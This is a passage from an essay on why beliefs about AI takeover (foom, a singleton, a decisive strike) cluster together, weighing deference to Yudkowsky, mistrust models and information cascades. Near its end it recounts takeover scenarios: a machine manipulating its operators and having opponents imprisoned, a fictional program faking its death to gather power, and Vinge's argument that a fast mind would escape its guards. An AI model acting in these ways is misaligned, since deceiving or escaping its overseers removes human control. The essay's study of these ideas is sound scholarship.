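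The founders of the field were also less independent of one another than they may appear. Commenters on Garfinkel's post argued about who had influenced whom. The writer Gwern Branwen described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky "with the serial numbers filed off". Another commenter cited a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky suggested letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. If ideas travelled in both directions, the bundle of beliefs did not come from Yudkowsky alone, but he and Bostrom were still not independent sources, because they had been exchanging ideas since 1998.

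One commenter offered Soares as a second highly capable person who had reached much the same view of AI risk as Yudkowsky. Another answered that MIRI was unlikely to have chosen a director who disagreed. Such selection could make Soares's agreement weaker evidence for the view, even if he had worked everything out for himself.

### How mistrust can tie unrelated beliefs together

Beliefs can also form bundles without a leader. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, asked why Americans who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses few risks. Their model leaves out ideology, a common explanation for such patterns, and assumes simply that people distrust evidence from those who disagree with them. Freeborn's factions, by contrast, form without any difference in trust.

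The model can be described as doctors choosing between two pills. They all know that the old pill works half the time, but not whether the new one works slightly more or slightly less often. In fact, it works slightly more often. Each doctor starts with a random probability that the new pill is better. In every round, the doctors who favour the new pill give it to a fixed number of patients and report the results to everyone. Those who favour the old pill learn nothing from their own patients, because they already know its success rate. If all the doctors fully trust one another, they always end up agreeing, but sometimes on the wrong pill.

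Weatherall and O'Connor then made the doctors unsure whether to believe a report. A doctor who hears one updates by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence:

P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) × P_f(not E)

H is the hypothesis that the new pill is better, and E is the reported result. P_i stands for the doctor's probabilities before the report and P_f for those afterwards. The rule averages what the doctor would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it were not, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Her trust in the report depends on how far her beliefs are from those of the colleague who made it:

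P_f(E) = max(1 − d × m × (1 − P_i(E)), 0)

Here d is the distance between their beliefs, and m is the strength of mistrust. If the two doctors have identical beliefs, d is 0 and she treats the report as certain. If d × m equals 1, the report doesn't change her belief. If it is greater than 1, she thinks the result less likely than she did before she heard about it, so a favorable report on the new pill lowers her opinion of it. In another version of the model, doctors ignore reports from colleagues whose beliefs are that far from their own.

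Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the new pill is better. She expected result E with 75% probability. If she were certain that E had happened, she would raise her estimate for the pill to 60%, and if she were certain that it hadn't, she would lower it to 20%. The table shows how the same report would affect her estimate, depending on who made it.

| d × m | Her trust in the report | Her new belief that the pill is better |
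|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 48% |

The doctors in the full model face a second choice as well, between two pills for an unrelated illness. They now measure distance over both questions:

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²)

where a₁ and a₂ are one doctor's probabilities on the two questions and b₁ and b₂ are the other's. Suppose two doctors both put 90% on the new pill for the first illness, but one puts 90% and the other 10% on the new pill for the second. They are 0.8 apart. If m is 1.5, d × m is 1.2, so neither will accept the other's evidence even about the illness on which they agree. In the same way, a forecaster who expects a singleton might dismiss a sceptic's data on chip production.

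Weatherall and O'Connor ran the simulation 1,024 times for each combination of settings and averaged the results. When mistrust was low, the doctors usually agreed on the truth about both illnesses. As mistrust rose, they more often split into lasting camps on both questions, and a doctor's answer to one predicted their answer to the other. This correlation was always stronger than when doctors judged trust separately for each question. It also appeared when half the doctors began certain of each answer to the first question, and when there were three questions, though with three the increase was usually smaller. When mistrust was very high, the correlation weakened because the doctors split into more camps, one for each combination of answers.

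Accuracy generally fell as mistrust rose, because only the doctors who favour the better pill produce evidence about it, and the mistaken doctors ignore them. But a little mistrust slightly increased the number of true beliefs, probably because it slowed the group down and kept it from settling too early on a wrong answer.

The paper describes its work as "how possibly" modelling, which shows that a process could produce factions but not that it produced any particular one. All the doctors in the model want the truth and report real results, whereas distrust could help if some of them were spreading falsehoods. Every doctor also starts with the same standing, so the model has no equivalent of an influential early thinker like Yudkowsky. It therefore supports the idea that a community can hold a bundle of beliefs together, but not that a few early thinkers created the bundle.

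The model is also hard to apply to the takeover beliefs because it deals with unrelated questions, and these beliefs are related. If foom makes a strike easier, people who reason well will tend to connect the two even if they trust everyone equally. Mistrust would then have to explain only the part of the correlation that the arguments don't justify.

Which beliefs end up together in the model also depends on chance. Doctors who favour the new pill for the first illness may favour the new pill for the second in one run and the old pill in the next. If mistrust alone had created the takeover cluster, believers in foom could have ended up expecting many rival AIs and a gradual handover of power. Three yes-or-no beliefs can divide people into two opposing camps in four ways. If all four were equally likely, mistrust would produce the actual combination a quarter of the time, so the fact that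 this combination matches the arguments is only weak evidence against mistrust as the cause. It is not evidence against the idea that the founders reasoned their way to these beliefs and everyone else copied them.

### Whether a social origin counts against a belief

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Foom could happen even if everyone who expects it got the idea from Yudkowsky. Similarly, most people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun from a teacher, and their belief is true even though few of them have checked it.

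The origin of a belief may still matter to the person who holds it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where students tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of how the world is. He noticed that students at Harvard tended to reject it, and he suspected that he would have too if he had gone there. Both groups had heard arguments, but their choice of university partly determined which ones convinced them. Philosophers call such a factor an irrelevant influence, because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Someone who expects a decisive strike might similarly wonder what they would think if their student society had read Hanson instead.

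Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that discoveries like Cohen's weaken a belief much by themselves. He argued that they often matter because they reveal that equally able people elsewhere reached the opposite view. Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), argued that people should lose confidence only to the extent that the discovery gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief in question. A woman would have such a reason if she learned that she believes in foom because of a pill that implants beliefs at random, but not if she learned that she believes it because she had an excellent teacher.

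Under Vavova's test, people who got the takeover beliefs from Yudkowsky need to judge how reliable he is on such questions without assuming that he is right about foom. Garfinkel assembled relevant evidence. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the debate with Hanson, he pictured a team with a few deep insights building such an AI in a basement. Progress has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which is evidence against the basement scenario, though a large company could still set off foom.

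Garfinkel called the list cherry-picked, and commenters criticized it for that and other reasons. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the earliest predictions, and he has disavowed his writing from before 2003. One commenter noted that his 1999 estimate of 2020 for transformative AI was far more accurate than the views of almost everyone else at the time, who hardly took the idea seriously. The list gives some reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence and his dates, but much less reason to think that his ideas about how intelligence works are wrong.

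Independent assessment is hard when beliefs come in clusters. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga described two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related moral questions, so if Ann sets aside everything in dispute, she has too little left to judge Beth's reliability. A believer in foom who tries to assess Hanson faces the same problem. They disagree about how innovation works, how much AI research depends on hardware and how many discoveries a small team can keep secret. Any judgment of his reliability will probably depend on one of these questions.

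Garfinkel separated influence from reliability with a thought experiment. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything he has written but never published it, and that a freak magnetic storm had implanted the same ideas in the brains of the people who would have read it. Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky's lack of influence in this case would be no reason to defer to him less. Deference should depend on how accurate and well justified his beliefs were. Garfinkel was answering people who treated Yudkowsky's influence as a reason to trust him, but the example works just as well against treating it as a reason to distrust him.

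The example leaves open whether the storm implanted only the conclusion that a strike is coming or the arguments for it too. People given only the conclusion should drop it once they learn about the storm, while people given the arguments could check them, as readers can now. One commenter also thought the example left out some evidence, because in the real world many intelligent people have considered Yudkowsky's opinions and agreed with him, whereas a storm victim's agreement would not be evidence.

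Garfinkel later wrote that he had not supported his post's central claim well enough, because he had listed Yudkowsky's mistakes without weighing them against Yudkowsky's long experience and role in developing the arguments. He also thought he should have explained how he chose the examples. But he still believed that deference to Yudkowsky significantly influenced many people's views.

Garfinkel also repeated his criticism that nobody should have been very confident in a fast takeoff in the early 2000s, because its supporters had not yet answered many possible objections. As partial evidence, he noted that a number of people became much more sympathetic to slow takeoffs after others published arguments for them. This supports his criticism but fits poorly with the social-origin explanation. People who had accepted a fast takeoff purely on Yudkowsky's authority would have had little reason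 to change their minds while he still held his view. Some may have switched to a new authority, but if arguments played any part, others must have found the new ones better.

### Deferring to decide what to think about

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight but thought Garfinkel had judged him by the wrong standard. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he argued that deferring to others on such large questions is mainly useful for deciding which ideas and arguments to take seriously. There are too many ideas for anyone to examine all of them, and people rarely find an important one early. Ngo thought people who break new ground should be expected to have "a mixed track record", because they make big claims that can turn out to be wrong.

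If people defer in only this way, Yudkowsky's influence explains why they thought about foom but not why they accepted it, so shared reasoning could still explain their acceptance. However, they would still have let him choose which arguments they examined. Someone who spends a year examining the case for foom because Yudkowsky thought it important may check every argument they read, yet spend no time on the possibility that thousands of ordinary AI systems gradually take over the economy.

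Garfinkel replied that being an unusually innovative thinker is no reason to give a person's probability estimates extra weight. The community already took AI risk seriously, so the important question now was whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example of why the number matters. Work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity does lasting good only if AI doesn't wipe out humanity first. If the chance of extinction from AI is 99.99%, a figure that Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work matters in one case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the work matters in half of all cases and is 5,000 times as valuable. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95%, which would reduce the factor to ten.

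Richard Ngo answered that people should defer to whole worldviews instead of going question by question. He developed the idea a few weeks later in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), which describes a student using two worldviews to think about applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to one, she will probably get in but regret going, while according to the other, she will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there. If she averages the two predictions on each question, she concludes that she has a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, which is more optimistic than either worldview. Ngo's solution is to work out what she should do under each worldview and then combine the recommendations. Under both, she should not put much effort into applying.

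This way of deferring would keep the takeover beliefs together. Someone who borrowed Yudkowsky's opinion on foom, Hanson's on the singleton and a general's on the strike would end up with a mixture, but someone who follows Ngo and relies on Yudkowsky's worldview has to treat all three beliefs as a package, because separating them would lose the connections between them. A community that deferred in this sensible way could show a strong takeover cluster even if hardly anyone had checked those connections. Ngo worried about cycles in which everyone adopts opinions that others formed by deferring, and he hoped his approach would encourage people to develop their own worldviews.

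### Whether the community's movement is evidence

Ngo also argued that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was much better evidence about him than anything in Garfinkel's post. Gwern argued similarly that the organizations whose researchers now study AI risk would not exist without Yudkowsky, and that everyone else in the field was "downstream" of him.

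Supporters of the social-origin explanation could cite Gwern's remark as evidence. If everyone in the field is downstream of Yudkowsky, their agreement may show how far his ideas have spread instead of how good they are. Garfinkel also denied that a forecaster is shown to be well calibrated when other people move towards their view. Suppose that in 2020 someone had put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but to figures much closer to zero than to 50%. The 50% estimate might still have been far too high, even though others had moved towards it.

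Ngo's argument would be circular if the community had moved toward Yudkowsky's views only because its members deferred to him. People would be trusting him because others agreed with him, and those others would agree because they trusted him. To use invented numbers, suppose that a member who checks Yudkowsky's arguments has a 60% chance of accepting them if he is right and a 20% chance if he is wrong. Her acceptance is useful evidence because it is three times as likely if he is right. A member who defers has a 90% chance of accepting them either way, so his acceptance is not evidence. If half the members check and half defer, and nobody can tell which are which, a random member has a 75% chance of accepting the arguments if Yudkowsky is right and a 55% chance if he is wrong. That member's acceptance is still evidence, but the ratio has fallen from 3 to about 1.4.

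In *Ingroup Deference*, the economist Philip Trammell (2023) considered when effective altruists should defer to their own community. He proposed judging whether agreement on an unusual belief is useful by where the belief came from, which people who have followed the community's thinking can tell. If members began with ordinary views and changed them because of something they learned, it is reasonable to move towards the belief. If members held the unusual belief from the start, it makes sense to move towards what people outside the community think.

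He illustrated this with a population in which half the people initially give some event a probability of one third and the other half give it one half. A researcher studies the matter and settles on one half. She may have begun as a sceptic and found supporting evidence, or begun as an enthusiast and found nothing. In Trammell's example, the second possibility is eight times as likely, so someone who doesn't know where she started should raise their own probability by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 17 for someone who knows she was a sceptic.

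A community can also appear to change its view when none of its members have. Imagine a group of 100 people, 20 of whom believe in foom. Over ten years, 200 more people join, 160 of whom already believe in it. The share of believers rises from 20% to 60%, but nobody has changed their mind. To use this rise as evidence, an observer would need to know how many of the original sceptics were persuaded and by what. Some people did change their minds. The funder Holden Karnofsky, for example, was publicly dismissive of AI risk at first, but later came to take it seriously and wrote an account of why.

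Ngo's argument is therefore not entirely circular, but its strength depends on how many people changed their views as Karnofsky did. It also concerns a broader belief than the three in the cluster. Effective altruists moved towards the view that AI could be extremely dangerous, which a person can accept while expecting slow progress and many competing systems. Garfinkel reported that many people in the field had moved away from Yudkowsky's view of foom. When a commenter objected that belief in a gradual takeoff was very far from a consensus, Garfinkel agreed that there was no consensus against fast takeoffs. So even if the community's change of view shows that Yudkowsky was right to raise the alarm early, it gives little support to his account of how a takeover would happen.

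## How information cascades form, and whether AI takeover beliefs fit the model

The "deference cascades" that worried Garfinkel resemble information cascades, which economists have studied since the early 1990s. In an information cascade, people follow earlier public choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

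### How two matching answers can settle everyone else's

Suppose people must say publicly, one after another, whether foom will happen. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin. Suppose the right answer is yes; the arithmetic is the same if it is no.

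Maya answers first and goes by her evidence. Omar answers next and can tell from her answer what her evidence was. If his evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.

| Maya's evidence | Omar's evidence | Probability | Their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4/9 | Both say yes |
| Yes | No | 2/9 | Half the time both say yes, otherwise they split |
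| No | Yes | 2/9 | Half the time both say no, otherwise they split |
| No | No | 1/9 | Both say no |

Both therefore say yes with a probability of 5/9 and no with a probability of 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they split.

Suppose Maya and Omar both say yes, but the evidence of the next person, Nina, points to no. Two yeses are 2.5 times as likely if yes is right as if no is right, while her own evidence is twice as likely if no is right. The combined odds are 5 to 4 in favour of yes, so she says yes. She would have said the same if her evidence had pointed to yes, so the next person learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as Nina and also says yes, as does everyone after him. If Maya and Omar had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled out and Nina would have relied on her own.

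After ten people, there is only about a 0.05% chance that no cascade has begun. If each piece of evidence is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

which is 5/7 when p is 2/3. About 29% of cascades are therefore wrong. Maya would be wrong 33% of the time on her own, so a crowd of a million is barely more reliable than she is. If eleven people had answered without hearing one another, the majority would have been wrong only about 12% of the time. The 29% figure depends on the coin tosses, and it falls to 20% if people who are undecided always go by their own evidence.

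*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone knows beforehand that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for restaurant B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence and the first person's cancel out, so she relies on the 51% chance and chooses A. Everyone after her does the same, although the combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own evidence, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him. Banerjee called the harm she does to the others a "herd externality".

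Someone who decides early and has slightly better evidence can have even more influence. If Maya's evidence were right 70% of the time and everyone else's two-thirds of the time, Omar would side with her even against his own evidence. Everyone would copy her, and the whole crowd would be wrong 30% of the time. So even if most people in AI safety had copied Yudkowsky, he might have been early and only slightly better informed than they were.

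### What people do in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997. Participants each drew a ball privately from one of two urns, then took turns guessing aloud which urn it had come from. Cascades often formed, and some settled on the wrong urn.

Later experiments suggest that people hold on to their own evidence longer than the model assumes. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. The average participant abandoned her own evidence only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified it. When following others was the better choice, most participants did not follow them.

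Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, reanalysed largely the same data, covering 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They argued that Weizsäcker had used the results to estimate how reliable the private evidence was, when he could have used the true figures set by the experimenters. With the true figures, participants followed others in 60% of the cases in which they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. When their own evidence was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. The average participant went against her own evidence once the chance that it was wrong reached about 61%. In the worked case, the chance that Nina's evidence was wrong was only 56%, so a typical participant in her place would probably have said no, and the next person would have learned something from her answer.

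These results suggest that cascades start later and contain more information than the model implies. But participants in these experiments usually know exactly how reliable the evidence is, while an AI forecaster doesn't know how reliable a hunch about self-improvement is, or how much to trust Yudkowsky's judgment. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were easier to influence when they were less certain of their own judgment, so forecasters may defer more readily than participants in the urn experiments.

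### Copying three answers at once

The standard cascade model covers one question, but the cluster of takeover beliefs involves three. Someone who copies another person's answers to all three ends up holding the beliefs together without doing any of the reasoning that might connect them.

Imagine 80 people, 40 of whom copy a teacher who believes in foom, the singleton and the decisive strike. The other 40 decide each question separately, with five people holding each of the eight possible combinations of answers. Sixty people then believe in foom, and 50 of those (83%) also expect a singleton. Of the 20 who reject foom, only 10 (50%) expect one. The two beliefs are correlated even though nobody except perhaps the teacher has thought about how they are related.

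The beliefs are correlated because the same people do the copying on every question. If a random half of the group had copied an expert on foom, and a separately chosen random half had copied an expert on world government, the beliefs would have been unrelated. Each belief would still have had just as many followers. Bundle copying therefore requires people to trust someone in general, even on subjects where that person hasn't shown good judgment.

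*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* reports an experiment suggesting that such trust can form for trivial reasons. Participants chose between political candidates based on trivial characteristics, then learned their candidate's randomly assigned view on a controversial issue. Those whose candidate held the right-wing view agreed with it more (a median score of 56) than those whose candidate held the left-wing view (39). Among Democrats the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Someone who came to admire Yudkowsky for his essays on reasoning might similarly drift towards his view of the singleton. But his readers chose him for something more relevant than a trivial characteristic, and the experiment measured a shift in one opinion, not the adoption of a whole set.

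Copying can also strengthen connections that are real but weak. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy examined 22,572 correlations between pairs of answers in a long-running American survey to find out why lifestyle and politics go together. In their simulations, people mixed with others like themselves and influenced one another, and very small initial links between a lifestyle and an ideology grew much stronger. If foom makes a strike somewhat more likely, a close-knit community could strengthen that modest connection until almost everyone who accepts one belief accepts the other. The connection would then originate in shared reasoning but owe its strength to social influence.

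Ideally, researchers would measure how much of a bundle of beliefs is accidental by letting it form several times in separate groups. *The marginal majority effect* describes an experiment that did this on a small scale. Americans gave their opinions on 20 statements after learning whether more Democrats or more Republicans in their group supported each one. The eight groups had no contact with one another, so the researchers could compare which opinions each party adopted in each group. Nobody can rerun the history of AI safety, but people who studied the same questions with little contact with LessWrong are a rough substitute for a separate group.

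### Whether takeover beliefs meet the conditions

Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for examples of cascades in which people choose in sequence and combine private evidence with what they learn from earlier choices. They also looked for cases where people see those choices without hearing explanations, and where nobody rewards or punishes them for agreeing.

Takeover beliefs formed in sequence, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom published years before most of today's believers had thought about AI. Private evidence is harder to find, since most people who discuss foom have read the same public essays and papers. An engineer who has watched training runs at an AI company may know something about how quickly systems improve, but nobody else learns it if she simply endorses foom. A student who defers to others without any evidence of his own isn't in a cascade in the strict sense, because he has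 no private evidence to ignore, but his agreement still adds no information.

A version of the model in which evidence takes effort to acquire fits better. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, shows that having to make even a little effort can stop people from investigating. After hearing Maya's answer, Omar gains nothing by finding his own evidence, since it would either confirm her answer or leave him undecided. He therefore copies her, and everyone after him does the same. Forming a careful view of foom can take months, so people have a much stronger reason to rely on someone who has already done the work.

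The condition about explanations fails more clearly. Yudkowsky, Hanson and many others have published their reasons at great length. In the model, if people could see all the earlier evidence as well as the answers, they would almost certainly reach the right answer eventually. In practice, people pass on only some of their reasons, and they are especially likely to leave out those they got from others. The review shows that wrong cascades can still form and last forever when people share only part of their evidence, or when learning someone's reasons takes even a little effort, as checking a 20,000-word essay does.

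Forecasters also give probabilities, which reveal much more than a yes or no. In the worked case, Maya would say 67%. Omar would say 80% if his evidence agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't, so Nina could work out what both of them had seen. Her own evidence would then change her number, and later people could learn from that number. A cascade can't form if every small change in a person's belief changes the answer they give. Cascades become possible when people round their numbers heavily or face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to leave a job to work on AI safety.

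People who share exact probabilities can still become overconfident if they count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose that only Maya has any evidence, and she says 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Everyone after her wrongly treats each earlier answer as independent and multiplies the odds together. Omar repeats her 2 to 1. Nina hears 2 to 1 from two people and concludes that the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The next person multiplies all three answers and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. The fifth person gets 256 to 1, or 99.6%, and is almost certain because of one weak piece of evidence. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied a model with this mistake, in which people become highly confident of wrong beliefs even though they share precise numbers.

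Ordinary cascades don't produce near-certainty. In the worked case, even someone whose own evidence supports the cascade reaches only 83% confidence. If followers who have done little checking are 95% sure of a takeover, they have probably either counted the same opinions many times or copied one person's confidence.

The two processes also differ in how people respond to contrary evidence. An ordinary cascade is fragile because it contains the evidence of only a few people, however many have joined it. A single public report, even one slightly less reliable than one person's private evidence, can make people use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave the possible example of a New Mexico village where 84 farmers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share who planted it rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947, but fell to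 3% two years later because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. With repeated counting, by contrast, confidence grows as more people join, so the belief becomes harder to change.

Unlike people in the basic model, forecasters can change their answers. The shift towards slow takeoffs after others published arguments for them would be expected whether belief in foom had been a fragile cascade or people had simply weighed the new arguments.

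Frequent public evidence should help correct mistakes. In the 1992 model, if private evidence is right 75% of the time, a group of 1,000 has an 81% chance of settling on the right answer without public evidence, 86% with an average of one public report and 98% with ten. AI news arrives constantly, but most of it concerns what current systems can do. It provides much less evidence about whether a far more capable system would seize control, and people who interpret it differently may not come to agree.

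People also gain and lose by agreeing with others, which the basic model rules out. Attacking a popular argument may win someone admiration on a forum that values independent thought, but hurt their prospects with an employer or funder committed to the opposite view. Where dissenters are penalized, conformity grows stronger as more people conform, and a little new evidence won't break it. Dissent can be more persuasive where people admire it. The review describes models in which people infer that anyone willing to contradict the crowd must have unusually good evidence, and some then follow the dissenter.

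The strict cascade model therefore fits the takeover beliefs rather poorly, mainly because forecasters publish their reasons and probabilities. Versions in which people skip laborious investigation, or count borrowed opinions as independent, fit better.

### Clarke's warning about ten people

In his 2022 post on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, Clarke warned that the same opinions could be counted repeatedly. He suspected that few people who reported timelines had formed independent impressions, and that everyone was updating on everyone else's views when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

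Clarke feared that people might become too confident because they overestimated their evidence, and that the community might conclude it had largely settled the question because its members kept hearing the same answers. Clarke also feared that groups of friends might converge on similar dates for no good reason, and that people who didn't discuss how they deferred would not have to check whether they were doing it sensibly.

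The post is about when advanced AI will arrive, and someone can expect it in 2030 without expecting foom or a strike. But Clarke thought the problem also affected other beliefs, such as estimates of the probability of doom. The takeover beliefs may be even more vulnerable to it than timelines, because forming a view on three connected questions takes more work than forming a view on one date.

A commenter on the post described tracing one such belief to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted had said so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who cited other smart people and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The commenter had therefore learned almost nothing from the belief's popularity except that Hassabis held it. A belief that spreads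 this way may still be true, and about a year later Hassabis turned out to be right.

Another commenter argued that asking for technical reasons doesn't solve the problem. If someone cites a technical fact to explain why AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may think they are responding to the fact when they are using it as an excuse to defer to the speaker. He said that apparent technical evidence is "nearly always disguised testimonial evidence" to some degree. For example, a listener might accept that an AI could design a better version of itself in a week because Yudkowsky says so, and remember only the argument. If a stranger had made the same argument, the listener might have asked how the AI would test the new version. This mechanism is plausible, but "nearly always" is a strong claim, and the commenter gave no data for it.

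A third commenter described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. If Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, argues that these methods can't produce general intelligence, people who don't take him seriously might respond by expecting it even sooner. Strong mistrust produces the same reaction in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. Anti-deference can make a group more uniform without anyone copying anyone else.

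### Naming sources and reporting independent impressions

As a remedy, Clarke wanted people to name their sources and say how they deferred to them, and to ask others how they arrived at their views. He suggested statements such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", referring to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In another of his examples, someone spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's forecasting framework, gets a median of 2030 and admits that they don't know whether they accept all the framework's assumptions.

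This lets a listener discount repeated opinions. If ten people expect foom and six say they are relying on Yudkowsky, the listener has heard at most five separate judgments, counting Yudkowsky's own. She can also spot when two people rely on each other. But the remedy works only if people know where their beliefs came from, and they may not if they have mistaken deference for persuasion. They must also be willing to tell. The commenter who traced the belief to Hassabis said he had spent the past year asking people whom they deferred to, and they hadn't answered.

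In the cascade model, a group benefits when people report independent impressions. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people who decide without looking at others "sacrificial lambs." They are more likely to be wrong, but everyone who comes later can learn from their answers. People who hear a respected forecaster's number first may stop contributing evidence of their own, so an organizer who wants to know what a group thinks about foom should collect everyone's estimates before revealing any.

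At least one AI forecaster now usually states probabilities closer to an independent impression than to an all-things-considered view, to avoid deference cascades. This reduces repeated counting but can make the number hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster's independent impression of foom is 60% and her all-things-considered view is 30%. If she says 50%, listeners can't tell how much of that comes from other people. Stating both numbers would solve this. But the forecaster who follows this practice finds it hard to separate the two completely, because even the less deferential view comes from talking to many people.

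There is good theoretical reason to think these remedies help, but little direct evidence that they have made AI forecasts more accurate. One commenter on Clarke's post suggested an experiment that could measure part of the problem. Researchers would ask people for their probability of some claim about AI, show them another person's estimate and ask again. They could then compare the revised estimate with the result of multiplying the two original sets of odds. Under this rule, someone who began at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) and heard 75% (3 to 1) should move to 50%. The rule makes sense only if the other person's estimate rests on separate evidence, so a second round could tell participants that two advisers had relied on the same source and test whether they corrected for it.

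Disclosure also can't make people independent if they all learned which objections matter from the same few essays.

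## What the founding texts argued and how they passed it on

The essays from which today's forecasters learned which objections matter belong to a literature much older than LessWrong. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of ideas about dangerous AI from 1863 to 1993, while he headed MIRI (then the Singularity Institute). He concluded that the ideas had changed gradually as people passed them on, rather than appearing all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men". He hoped the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often someone reaches such conclusions independently.

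The three takeover beliefs first appear separately in Muehlhauser's timeline. The timeline can't show how convincing the beliefs were, because he collected forerunners of the ideas, not people who had considered and rejected them.

### Where each belief first appeared

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing breaking German codes during the war, wrote in 1959 that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Since the two men had been colleagues, these early statements of something like foom may not be independent. The idea appeared even earlier in John W. Campbell's short story *The Machine* (1935), in which a thinking machine is given the task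 of making a better machine and improves itself more and more rapidly.

Good's famous 1965 passage contains no timescale, so even foom, meaning a rise within days to months, goes beyond what he stated there. In 1970, he explained why people couldn't rely on switching the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned or executed. A takeover by these means would presumably require years.

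Good opened the 1965 paper by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998, according to the New Statesman (2023), he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He was still writing about multiple machines and competing countries. Good therefore held the first belief in some form and came to expect a takeover, but these writings include neither a singleton nor a decisive strike.

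The British writer C. Maxwell Cade made a separate argument for a singleton in 1966. He reasoned that any nation with a superhuman machine would let it make major policy decisions, because withholding information from it would make its advice worse. A nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, which would have to hand control to machines of their own or submit. Cade thought this would end with "a single supreme central authority" over the Earth. His argument doesn't depend on the machine improving itself, but it requires one side to win outright, and rivals with similar machines might instead have deterred one another.

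Novelists were the first to combine the three ideas. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, also from 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one computer improves itself enough to take control of the planet. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program that has learned to increase its own intelligence fakes its death, gathers power in secret and then turns against people. But a single villain and a sudden climax help a plot, so combining the ideas in a novel is weak evidence that they belong together.

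### How the beliefs came together

Good's argument reached the later community largely through the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted the 1965 passage and added a reason to expect rapid progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out actions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would be as large an advance over people as people were over animals. He imagined a "post-human era" within a month or two of the breakthrough, or within a day or two. He mostly assumed that faster progress would include the creation of still more intelligent minds, writing that there "seems no reason" why it wouldn't.

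Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and over several years the prisoner could surely find "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. The decisive strike includes a similar step, in which the AI gets past its guards before they can respond.

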